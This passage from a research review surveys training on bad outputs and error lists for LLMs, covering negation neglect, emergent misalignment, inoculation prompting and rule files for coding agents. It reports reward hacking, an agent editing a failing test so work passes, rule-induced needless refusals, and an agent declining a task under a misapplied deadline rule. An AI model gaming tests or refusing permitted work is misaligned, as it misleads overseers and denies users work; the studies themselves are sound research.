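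| Strong penalty on them | 56% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With the larger margin, training continued long after the model already favored the alternatives, and it ended up repeating single words. A strong penalty preserved the quality of the writing but left almost half of the phrases in place.

Hasan and colleagues found the same trade-off in code. When they removed the SFT term from LPO, the share of insecure programs fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the share of coding tasks solved dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. Some of the output was no longer valid code, and a checking program may find no errors to report in invalid code. In both studies, a developer who counted only errors would have chosen the worse model.

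## Experiments that use bad outputs as ordinary training text

The training methods covered so far mostly make a bad output less likely. SFT on a faulty call with a written warning makes the call more likely, in the hope that the model will write it only after such a warning. In experiments from 2026, the warning often had little effect.

### Documents that deny their own claims

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, invented six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on Python programming. For each claim they generated about 10,000 documents that presented it as true. They then added several sentences at the start and end of each document saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on one claim at a time, and used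 50 questions per claim to measure how often it treated the claim as true.

| What the model read | Belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

In training, the warnings lowered belief by less than four points, although the same warnings mostly worked when placed in the model's prompt. Reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Training on documents that labeled the claims as fictional, or as having a 3% chance of being true, still raised the belief rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 12% to more than 97%. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 showed the same effect.

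When the documents also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, belief fell only to 39.9%, and it stayed highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the negation inside the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold") worked much better. Mayne and colleagues tested this on two claims, and belief fell to 0% and 7%. The 7% was for the claim that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. When they excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%, so the model had apparently learned to associate the man's name with "dentist" because the two kept appearing together.

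In a test closer to the use of negative examples, Mayne and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, with a warning before each one, such as "The model should not produce responses like this." Qwen3-30B then misbehaved about as often as it did after training on the same conversations without warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training data, and some other models didn't show it.

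A developer can't easily apply the successful fix to a faulty calendar call, because the call has no place for the word "not". The nearest equivalent would be to describe the error in a sentence ("A call without a date fails") and leave out the call itself.

### Why the warning has so little effect

A model can learn to predict these documents without affirming their claims. Mayne and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B on documents about an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, with warnings that it never happened. They added 150 questions to the training data, paired with the model's own earlier answers, which denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The loss on the documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the answers, and the model kept denying the eruption. When they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model quickly became more likely to affirm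 the eruption.

The loss therefore doesn't favour belief over disbelief, but training tends to move the model towards belief unless something counteracts it. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias and don't determine its cause.

In a brief extra test, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left that paragraph out of the loss, and trained the model to write the whole document as its answer. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. A likely reason is that SFT pushes less on tokens that are already likely. If the paragraph raises the probability of "Sheeran" from 0.01 to 0.95, the push on that token falls from 0.99 to 0.05. A general warning that something false will follow doesn't indicate which claim is coming, so the claim's words remain surprising and have a large effect on the weights.

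### Training on answers given with the warning in view

Models take account of warnings in a prompt, so one remedy is to train on the answers they give when a warning is present. In-context distillation does this with two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, answers questions about the documents with both the documents and the warning in its prompt. The other, the student, is trained on the documents without the warning and is also trained to match the teacher's answers.

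*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) compared this with a new method on Qwen3-8B, using two claims from *Negation Neglect* and two new sets of invented people and things. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the claims as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 novelists | 50 mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Distillation | 95 | 100 | – | – |
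| Goggles | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction to the gradient at each training step. Penman trained the networks on thousands of other subjects to produce corrections that make the student answer like a teacher model that was given the warning. The training took about 190 H100-hours. The trained networks work on new documents that contain no warning. Distillation, by contrast, needs new questions and teacher answers for each subject, so Penman didn't run it on the last two sets.

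The simpler method did at least as well for two claims. Goggles also must be retrained for each base model and each type of warning, and it stops working if the learning rate is lower than the one it was trained with. Penman tested beliefs rather than behaviour, so it is unknown whether either method would teach a model to avoid a faulty tool call. A developer could easily try distillation with an error checklist by having the model answer requests with the list in its prompt, then training it to give those answers without the list.

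### When a narrow fault spreads

Training on bad outputs can also affect behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on conversations in which the assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards the models gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions. The rate was roughly two thirds lower on 48 separate questions that the team had fixed in advance, so the eight questions exaggerate the effect.

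*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversations presented as educational, so it depended on the context of the insecure code as well as the code itself.

Later work found the same spread with other data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training GPT-4.1 on "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They also produced it with answers that were merely odd, such as a professed love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The recorder result suggests that training on outputs with a missing date could have unwanted effects too, even though that fault is far more innocent than a hidden security hole. Anyone who trains on bad outputs should also test the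 model on unrelated questions.

### Asking for the fault during training

Tan and colleagues proposed a remedy they call inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that requests the bad behaviour to each training example, then remove it when the model is in use. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment in all three of their settings.

A simpler experiment shows that an instruction in the training examples can selectively keep a model from picking up the trait it describes. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

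Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad text less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The calendar example illustrates the size of the effect. The closing brace that ends the call too early has a probability of 0.73. The other two probabilities in the table are invented.

| Instruction in the training example | Probability of the brace | Push on its logit |
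|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| "Leave out the date" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "Do not leave out the date" | 0.40 | 0.60 |

By this reasoning, a request for the error should protect the model, while a warning against it could make the damage worse.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea on four faults in *Inoculation Prompting*. They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the fault before training, and correlated this with how well the instruction protected the model.

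| Fault in the training data | Model | Example of an instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
| Higher scores for reviews that mention ambience | Llama 3 8B | "Reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment than other reviews" | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with whatever the user proposes | Gemma 2B | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | 0.57 |
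| Rude replies | Qwen2 7B | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" | 0.69 |

The best instructions reduced each fault while mostly preserving what the developer wanted the model to learn. With two of the four instructions in the programming test, Qwen2 7B wrote more correct programs after training only on cheating solutions than it had before training. Showing the model a cheating solution as an example worked about as well as the best written instruction. Wichers and colleagues also tried the usual way of using a checklist, which is to train normally and add a good instruction afterwards, such as a note that the user may be wrong. This worked less well than inoculation.

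The surprise account doesn't explain every result. No instruction made Qwen2 cheat before training, yet inoculation protected it. A small change in wording, from "Behave as if" to "Respond as if", also made the instruction about the user's solution much less effective. The method requires a developer to know the fault in advance, and preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens in longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request.

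### Where inoculation leaks

Inoculated models sometimes show a fault without being asked to, which makes it harder to manage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model looked safe in the standard test but gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions. Tan and colleagues also found that ordinary instructions about writing code could bring the misalignment back. A developer who tests only with the usual prompt could miss this.

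Sometimes the request doesn't bring out the fault. In the misalignment tests from *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the original models often didn't misbehave when asked, possibly because they refuse harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, traced part of the leakage to adding the request to every example, because the model then never sees the wanted behaviour under a normal prompt. They studied six combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice. Both traits appeared together in 95% of the training examples, and the other 5% were clean.

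Their method adds the request only to the mixed examples. The clean examples get various other prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted trait, and are repeated often enough to make up 25% of the training run. Compared with ordinary inoculation, this reduced leakage in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples equally often but keeping the request on them helped less, so the different prompts themselves help.

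Training on the clean 5% alone taught the model less of the wanted trait in a short run and made many of its answers unusable in a full-length run.

Leakage rose substantially when bad examples were missorted into the clean group, but hardly changed when clean examples were missorted into the bad group. It is therefore safer to put only examples that are clearly free of the fault in the clean group, even if few remain. The model still shows the unwanted trait when someone asks for it directly. The researchers also made their sorting errors at random, while a real classifier may keep missing the same subtle cases.

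### Steering instead of asking

Preventative steering replaces the request with a steering vector that promotes the fault. The developer adds the vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Researchers in SPAR, a fellowship programme, compared this method with inoculation by testing both on flattery in mathematics answers, deliberately wrong trivia answers, reward hacking and mixtures of languages.

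Steering suppressed flattery better than inoculation did, with no loss of mathematical accuracy. In most settings it also left less of a hidden trigger, as the steered models showed less of the fault than the inoculated ones when the researchers put the inoculation request back after training. But the result depends on the vector. One derived from prompts close to the mathematics task removed nearly all the flattery, while a more general one did worse than inoculation.

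The comparison provides little evidence about emergent misalignment. Both methods reduced it to zero, but without either method it was only 2.6% after training on wrong trivia and 1.4% after training on reward hacking. The researchers measured it with the eight questions from *Emergent Misalignment*, and repeating those questions many times doesn't show how a model would answer others. Inoculation also has a practical advantage because it only requires changing the text, so it works with a commercial fine-tuning service, while steering requires access to the model's activations.

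### Learning from wrong solutions

Bad text can also be useful training material without a warning that it is bad or a request for it. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the reference. They then ran SFT on either the right or the wrong solutions, about 3,600 of each. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

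| Model | Maths, right solutions | Maths, wrong solutions | General, right solutions | General, wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

The wrong solutions led to much better general reasoning in every model, by 12 points on average. Tian and colleagues argue that right solutions resemble one another, so the model soon learns their shortcuts, while wrong ones are more varied and keep it exploring. Models trained on wrong solutions were less certain of each next token and wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often.

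Many of the "wrong" solutions may have been right, though. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the 3,660 errors. If its labels are accurate, 2,599 of them (71%) were evaluation errors, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the software had misread a correct answer.

A second experiment, which used general-knowledge questions from MMLU, is a better test because Gemini attributed only 23% of those errors to the evaluation. On subjects outside the training data, the advantage of training on wrong reasoning shrank to 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 points on two other tests, in planning and medicine. On general reasoning, the subject of the training data, the four Qwen models scored 2 to 5 points lower after training on wrong reasoning than after training on correct reasoning.

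Format may also account for some of the large gains in the first experiment. Untrained Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing should give about 10%, so the scores partly measure whether a model answers in a readable form.

Developers may be able to filter training data less strictly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6% on general reasoning after training on a mixture of right and wrong mathematics solutions, almost as high as after training on wrong solutions alone. Tian and colleagues then gave each example a weight of $\alpha(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta))$, where $\Delta$ is the fall in its loss since the previous pass and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Examples that the model learns slowly therefore count for more. This weighting raised the general reasoning score to 67.3% and the mathematics score from 52.7% to 55.2%.

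### Reconciling the results

A wrong solution can contain a lot of good reasoning. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the model misreads a distance on a graph by taking each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20. It then correctly divides 320 miles by five hours and answers 64 miles per hour, when the right answer is 32. SFT on this solution teaches the misreading along with otherwise sound method. A document about Sheeran's victory, by contrast, repeats the false claim throughout.

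The studies also tested different things. Mayne and colleagues asked models about the same claims that appeared in the training documents, while Tian and colleagues found gains mainly on subjects other than those in the training data. When both training and testing used general knowledge, genuine mistakes usually did some harm.

The difference between a warning and an inoculation request is harder to explain. Surprise probably plays a part, since a request for Spanish makes the words that follow easier to predict and a notice that a document is false doesn't. But the SPAR researchers also trained a model on Spanish, French and German text with instructions such as "never speak Spanish". Those instructions should have made the Spanish text more surprising and so taught the model to use more Spanish, but it ended up using less. Naming a trait in an instruction may sometimes be enough for the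 model to associate the two, whether the instruction asks for the trait or forbids it.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from how far each study looked beyond the training data. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil assistant" instruction stopped the fault from spreading, but their models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that models trained with warnings misbehaved most on questions close to the training data. A label on a bad output may therefore limit how far the behaviour spreads even when it fails to stop it. Removing the narrow fault, as Wichers and colleagues did, requires an instruction that specifically requests that fault.

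A developer doesn't need any of this for the calendar assistant, because they can add the missing date to each faulty call and run SFT on the corrected version. Inoculation makes more sense for a fault that is hard to edit out, such as flattery in thousands of otherwise useful answers.

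## Records of hand-written error lists in use

Most of the experiments above tested a fixed list on a fixed model. In daily use, developers keep adding to their lists for months while the models and projects change. Records from daily use show how lists grow and whether anyone removes old entries. They are weaker evidence of whether an entry works, because developers write rules for the errors that bother them and don't leave similar errors without rules for comparison.

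### A ledger of 118 failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept the most detailed record, in a personal repository (a folder of files with a full history of changes). The repository holds job applications, language-study notes and official deadlines, and three AI agent tools edited it daily under the same rule file. The owner's policy was to log every failure that might recur, with its fix. A search of these logs and the change history, with help from language models, produced a ledger of 118 failures, nearly all from six weeks in September and October 2026.

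Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 of the failures by adding or editing a rule and to 38 with code, such as a check that runs before the agent can save a change to the history. The other 57 led only to a correction in the affected file.

| Type of failure | Number | Came back | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
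| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 40 | 13 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 recurred. This figure makes the fixes look worse than they were, because any later failure of the same kind counted as a recurrence, while a fix counted as a success only after at least seven days without one, and many fixes were too recent to qualify. The ledger doesn't break down outcomes by type of fix, so it can't show whether written rules or code worked better.

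Stale documentation consists of statements that were once true, such as a file count that nobody updated. Two audits on one day found 35 of the 48 cases, so the total depends heavily on how hard someone looked. Each new check stopped one form of the problem, but another form appeared within nine days. Wrong counts appeared after a check was added for files that have to change together, and references to scripts that no longer existed appeared after a check was added for counts. Audits by a language model didn't solve the problem either, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only about half of 47 known stale statements per run in a test.

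The code's guard against destructive commands also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted such a command, and it could miss a real one written with an extra option. Still, in 74 recorded sessions it stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders.

### Replaying old failures without their fixes

A rule may stay in a file long after the model has stopped making the mistake. To test this, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi picked five old failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did the original task three times in each copy. The table shows how often each failure occurred.

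| Old failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping notes with a reset command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating at least twice the real running time | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

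Wrong counts were the only error that returned when its fix was missing. With the check in place, the agent's first attempt to save its work failed, and the error message listed the outdated lines and the correct number. The agent then corrected all of those lines.

The other rows are weaker evidence than they seem of whether the fixes are still needed. Both copies contained a written ban on em dashes, so that replay tested only the additional check. The agent never tried the reset command, so that replay did not test the block. In the last replay, the agent refused the task because an unrelated rule required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. It had read the computer's real date, which made the deadlines in the old files look close. The reversed decision was the only case in which the agent did the task without the written rule, and it read the newest entry first every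 time.

Older models made slightly more of the errors that the fixes target. Sonnet 5 put an em dash in one letter, which the check rejected. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the running time in two of three runs without the rule about estimates and in two of three with it.

With only three runs, an error that occurs in 30% of attempts would fail to appear about a third of the time. The original failures also involved other models, mostly from Anthropic's Opus series, so newer models may not be the reason the failures disappeared. One person wrote the rules, chose the failures and judged the results. The method is still useful. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a developer could afford many more at each model upgrade. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and setting a date to test it again.

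### Why rule files keep growing

In the same repository, the main rule file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check to limit its size, and the file shrank, but rules moved into other files. The total rule text peaked at 17,366 words, fell to 11,877 after a manual clean-up, and had grown to 15,122 three weeks later.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 people who had edited rule files for AI coding tools. Of these, 77 (78%) had changed rules to correct the model's errors.

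In the histories of public projects, however, Cai and colleagues could identify the reason for 504 rule changes, and only 32 (6%) were corrections. More than half extended the rules to new parts of a project or added background information. The researchers suggest that developers remember errors better than routine updates. Corrections may also be undercounted, because the researchers left out changes with no clear reason, and a correction is hard to recognize in the history unless the developer explains it.

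Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a rule and only 7 edited an existing one. Cai and colleagues describe the additions as mostly prohibitions. But they treated a new prohibition as a sign that a change was a correction, so that pattern is partly true by definition.

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over the file's recorded history. The study doesn't separate instructions that respond to errors from other kinds.

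Developers rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the removed instructions were lost in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files with such a rewrite, growth per commit (a saved set of changes) rose from 2.8% before the rewrite to 4.8% after it.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that developers forget why an instruction is there. Without the reason, they can't easily tell whether it is safe to delete. Testing the instructions one by one isn't enough, because two of them may prevent the same error, so that each looks useless while the other is present. A complete test of $n$ instructions would have to cover $2^n$ combinations. In Chakrabarti's model, the chance that a developer deletes an instruction of age $a$ is

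$$h(a) \approx s(a)\, e^{-ba}$$

Here $s(a)$ is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and $e^{-ba}$ is the chance that someone still knows the reason for it. Age is the number of commits since the instruction was added. The estimate for $b$ is 0.222, so the chance of deletion falls by about a fifth with each commit if $s$ stays the same. If a new instruction has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first commit, the chance falls to 4.6% at the second and 3.7% at the third. It shrinks so quickly that about three quarters of instructions would survive indefinitely, apart from wholesale rewrites. Chakrabarti's estimate is 74.5%.

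Old instructions might also survive because developers have already removed the bad ones. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation, and it fitted the data worse. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if they knew why they had written them.

If forgetting is the cause, writing down the reasons should help. In a simulation, one model maintained a prompt for another model that had to meet hidden requirements, mostly about format. After 51 rounds, the prompts had 211% more instructions than the reference prompts, but only 1.4% more when the first model could attach notes on why it had added each instruction. The notes kept the prompts short, but both versions met only 44% of the requirements, compared with about 86% for the reference prompts.

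A small test on rule files from 11 real repositories gave less clear results. One model reconstructed notes from the project history, and another used them to prune the files, removing 17% of the instructions. Agents then met 44.2% of the test's requirements, compared with 42.1% with the original files and 37.6% with files that a model had pruned without notes. Pruning with notes was therefore only slightly better than not pruning.

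The histories contain no evidence for Chakrabarti's warning that growing files eventually make agents useless. In the controlled tests by McMillan and by Zhang and colleagues, longer files did little measurable harm. Wasted upkeep may be the more immediate problem. A short note beside a rule, such as "added because Sonnet 4.5 left out dates", would take almost no effort and would help the next person decide whether the rule is still needed.

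### Reading a rule and being stopped by a check

Written rules seem to have some effect, but agents don't follow them reliably. Cai and colleagues compared 160 rules with the projects' files before and after each rule was added or changed. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Developers may have corrected some files by hand at the same time, so the rules may account for only part of the increase. In the survey, 18 of the 99 developers reported that rules had been ineffective or harmful.

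*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns written rules into automatic checks. A language model writes each check as a small program. For a rule such as "NEVER use npm run compile", the program intercepts that command and returns an error message that quotes the rule. Other programs search the code for forbidden patterns or examine dependencies between parts of a project. If a rule requires judgment, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

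Sharma tested this on 300 bug reports from 12 projects. In one comparison, a second model read the rule file and criticised the agent's work. Both the critic and the programs could send the work back up to five times.

| Method | Fixes that broke no rule | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rule file and a model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rule file and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

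The first column favours the automatic checks, because the same checks measured compliance. They also make mistakes, since human reviewers rejected about 17% of a sample of violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code. The second column is better evidence, because each project's own tests determined whether a bug was fixed. The gain of 13 bugs over the rule file alone is modest but probably not due to chance (p = 0.03). Extra attempts can't fully explain the gain, because the critic also offered them and didn't help. But a model wrote the rule files from existing documentation, so the results may differ for rules that people write after an error.

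*EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the information in a check from its power to stop the agent. Its repair agent has three checks: it may edit only the three most likely locations of a bug, its change must compile, and the change must pass tests that reproduce the bug before the full set of tests runs. In an advisory version, the agent sees the same results but can continue after failing a check. The study ran both versions with the same model on 300 bug reports.

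| Version | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% |
| Advisory checks | 72.7% |
| Enforced checks | 81.0% |

About a third of the improvement came from the information and two thirds from enforcement. Enforcement also lowered the cost per bug from $0.034 to $0.01, presumably because the agent wasted less work on bad changes. These checks concern evidence about a particular bug, and none comes from a list of known errors. But a check for required calendar parameters could work the same way, by refusing to send an incomplete call. For errors that software can detect, Meng and colleagues give a good reason to block the action as well as warn about it.

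### Lists of the signs of AI writing

Outside programming, the best-known error list is probably Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide that helps volunteers find undisclosed AI text in the encyclopedia. It describes habits such as inflating a subject's importance, and gives phrases to watch for and examples from real articles. Its editors didn't intend it as a list of prohibitions. They warn in an introductory note that removing the signs could just make AI text harder to detect while leaving more serious problems in place.

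People have used the Wikipedia guide as a list of prohibitions anyway. In August 2025, a columnist for Fast Company (2025) recommended pasting the whole guide into a prompt and reported noticeably better writing. Chen's *Humanizer* turned the guide into a ready-made prompt that tells a model to find and remove the patterns. According to Edwards (2026) in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, the January 2026 version listed 24 patterns and collected more than 1,600 GitHub stars within days. Hermes, an AI agent, now includes the prompt by default. This adoption shows demand for such a list, but not how well it works. The closest test of its effectiveness is Boggia's one-line instruction, which targeted only one habit.

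The habits also change. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. The study comes from Graphite, a search marketing company, though the company has published the data.

Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did, and GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often. Across the model families, 11 well-known habits became 21% to 50% weaker, but other habits remained or appeared. Astra used phrases that say what something is not, such as "rather than", 12 times as often as people did. It overused about 3,700 words and phrases, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of their combined total.

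These figures suggest that a list of writing habits goes out of date quickly, though they don't show why the dash declined or that suppressing it caused the new habits. Such a list also carries over poorly between companies' models, since 65% of the habits were specific to one model family. Wikipedia's volunteers have updated their guide, and by October 2026 its most common signs included leftover formatting symbols and disclaimers about sources. Someone who copied an older version into a prompt would have to update that copy too.

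### The rule against goblins

OpenAI used both a prompt and training to curb ChatGPT's habit of using the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

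The cause was a reinforcement learning reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the words also became more common without that prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as supervised fine-tuning data then strengthened this tendency.

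In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a rule to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the rule, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. A search of GPT-5.5's training data had turned up the six creatures the rule names, as well as frogs, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

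OpenAI doesn't report how well the prompt rule worked. It gives users a command that starts Codex without the rule by deleting every instruction line that mentions goblins. Removing the habit from the model took longer because OpenAI had to find the reward behind it and then train a new model. Druck describes the overuse as a feature of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which suggests that the training changes worked for later models.

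## Experiments with error lists written by models

People need time to write an error list and to remove rules that a newer model no longer needs. In HiTEC, a model wrote the list for each tool, but it based the list on eight general errors that people had written. Newer methods have a model write the whole list from records of failures. Most follow the same loop: collect failures, state each one as a rule, merge duplicates, test the result and put the rules in the prompt.

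### From 461 failures to 15 rules

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) applied this loop to Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 642 recorded failures of coding agents on 382 tasks, used 461 of them to make rules, and kept 100 other tasks for testing.

Each failure yields a short finding with the context, the action, its outcome, the evidence and the stage of the work. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent edits the failing test instead of the code. The resulting rule has five fields:

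| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The task asks for a fix to the code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | Change the test to get around the failure |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again |
| Apply at | Changing the project and checking the result |

Two rules count as duplicates only if they forbid the same action under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. A general rule can replace a specific one only if doing so restricts no additional legitimate work. Merging reduced the 461 findings to 15 rules, and the agent loads only those that fit the current instruction.

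Each test task mixes legitimate steps with one planted trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Three reviewers judged 300 runs with the rules and 300 without.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Some legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
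| Everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules added only 2.5% to the cost of a run. Their main side effect was to make the model too cautious, as the list of forbidden words did in the Taboo study. The rise in needless refusals was statistically significant, but the drop in completed work was not (p = 0.2).

The rules may work less well elsewhere than these figures suggest. The failures and the test tasks come from the same benchmark, and every test run used the same software project. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules. Dai and Wang report no ablations, so a simple reminder to be careful might account for part of the gain, and it's unclear whether the "Unless" and "Instead" fields matter. They checked each rule against written criteria, but don't report running the agent with and without that rule. The method also still depends on some manual work, because the benchmark's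 failures came with a reviewed label for the abnormal action.

### Rules without an answer key

*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* describes a method for finding a model's failures without anyone marking them. The model answers a question, rewrites the question in four ways and answers those versions too. The most common answer counts as right and the others as wrong. From each group, software picks the answer that the model was most confident in. The model then compares the two and writes one rule about what to do and one about what to avoid.

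One question is how many slices each person gets if Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each. The "avoid" rule is not to divide by three, which would leave Henry out. The prompt for each new question includes up to 30 stored rules of each kind, chosen for their similarity to the question.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test has 1,319 questions, so readers can calculate the counts from the percentages.

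| Version | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 82.49% | 1,088 |
| Full method | 87.49% | 1,154 |
| Without "avoid" rules | 86.88% | 1,146 |
| Without "do" rules | 87.19% | 1,150 |
| Random stored rules instead of similar ones | 87.41% | 1,153 |

The paper concludes that the "avoid" rules matter more, but the difference is only four questions. Random rules did almost as well as relevant ones, much as they did for Claude Code in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. Relevance mattered more on open-ended financial questions, where using random rules lost about a third of the gain. The score there measures overlap with a reference answer, so it may partly reflect style.

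Majority voting can select the wrong answer when an error is common. If the calendar assistant omits the date 73% of the time, most of its five answers will usually lack it, and the model may write a rule against the correct call. Answering each question several times also takes more computing power. Users waited 4.1 seconds instead of 2.1, even with the extra answers generated in parallel.

### Rewriting the prompt from failures

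In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the whole prompt. Their method runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects the model's output, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A model reads this record and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger validation set.

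GEPA then chooses which prompt to improve next from those that score highest on at least one validation task. A prompt that does poorly on average can therefore still be chosen if it is the only one that solves a particular task. This method raised the gain on four benchmarks to 12.4 points, from 6.1 when GEPA always improved the best prompt overall.

The final prompts mix warnings with positive advice. One prompt for a system that searches in several steps includes the warning "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" and instructions for finding the missing document.

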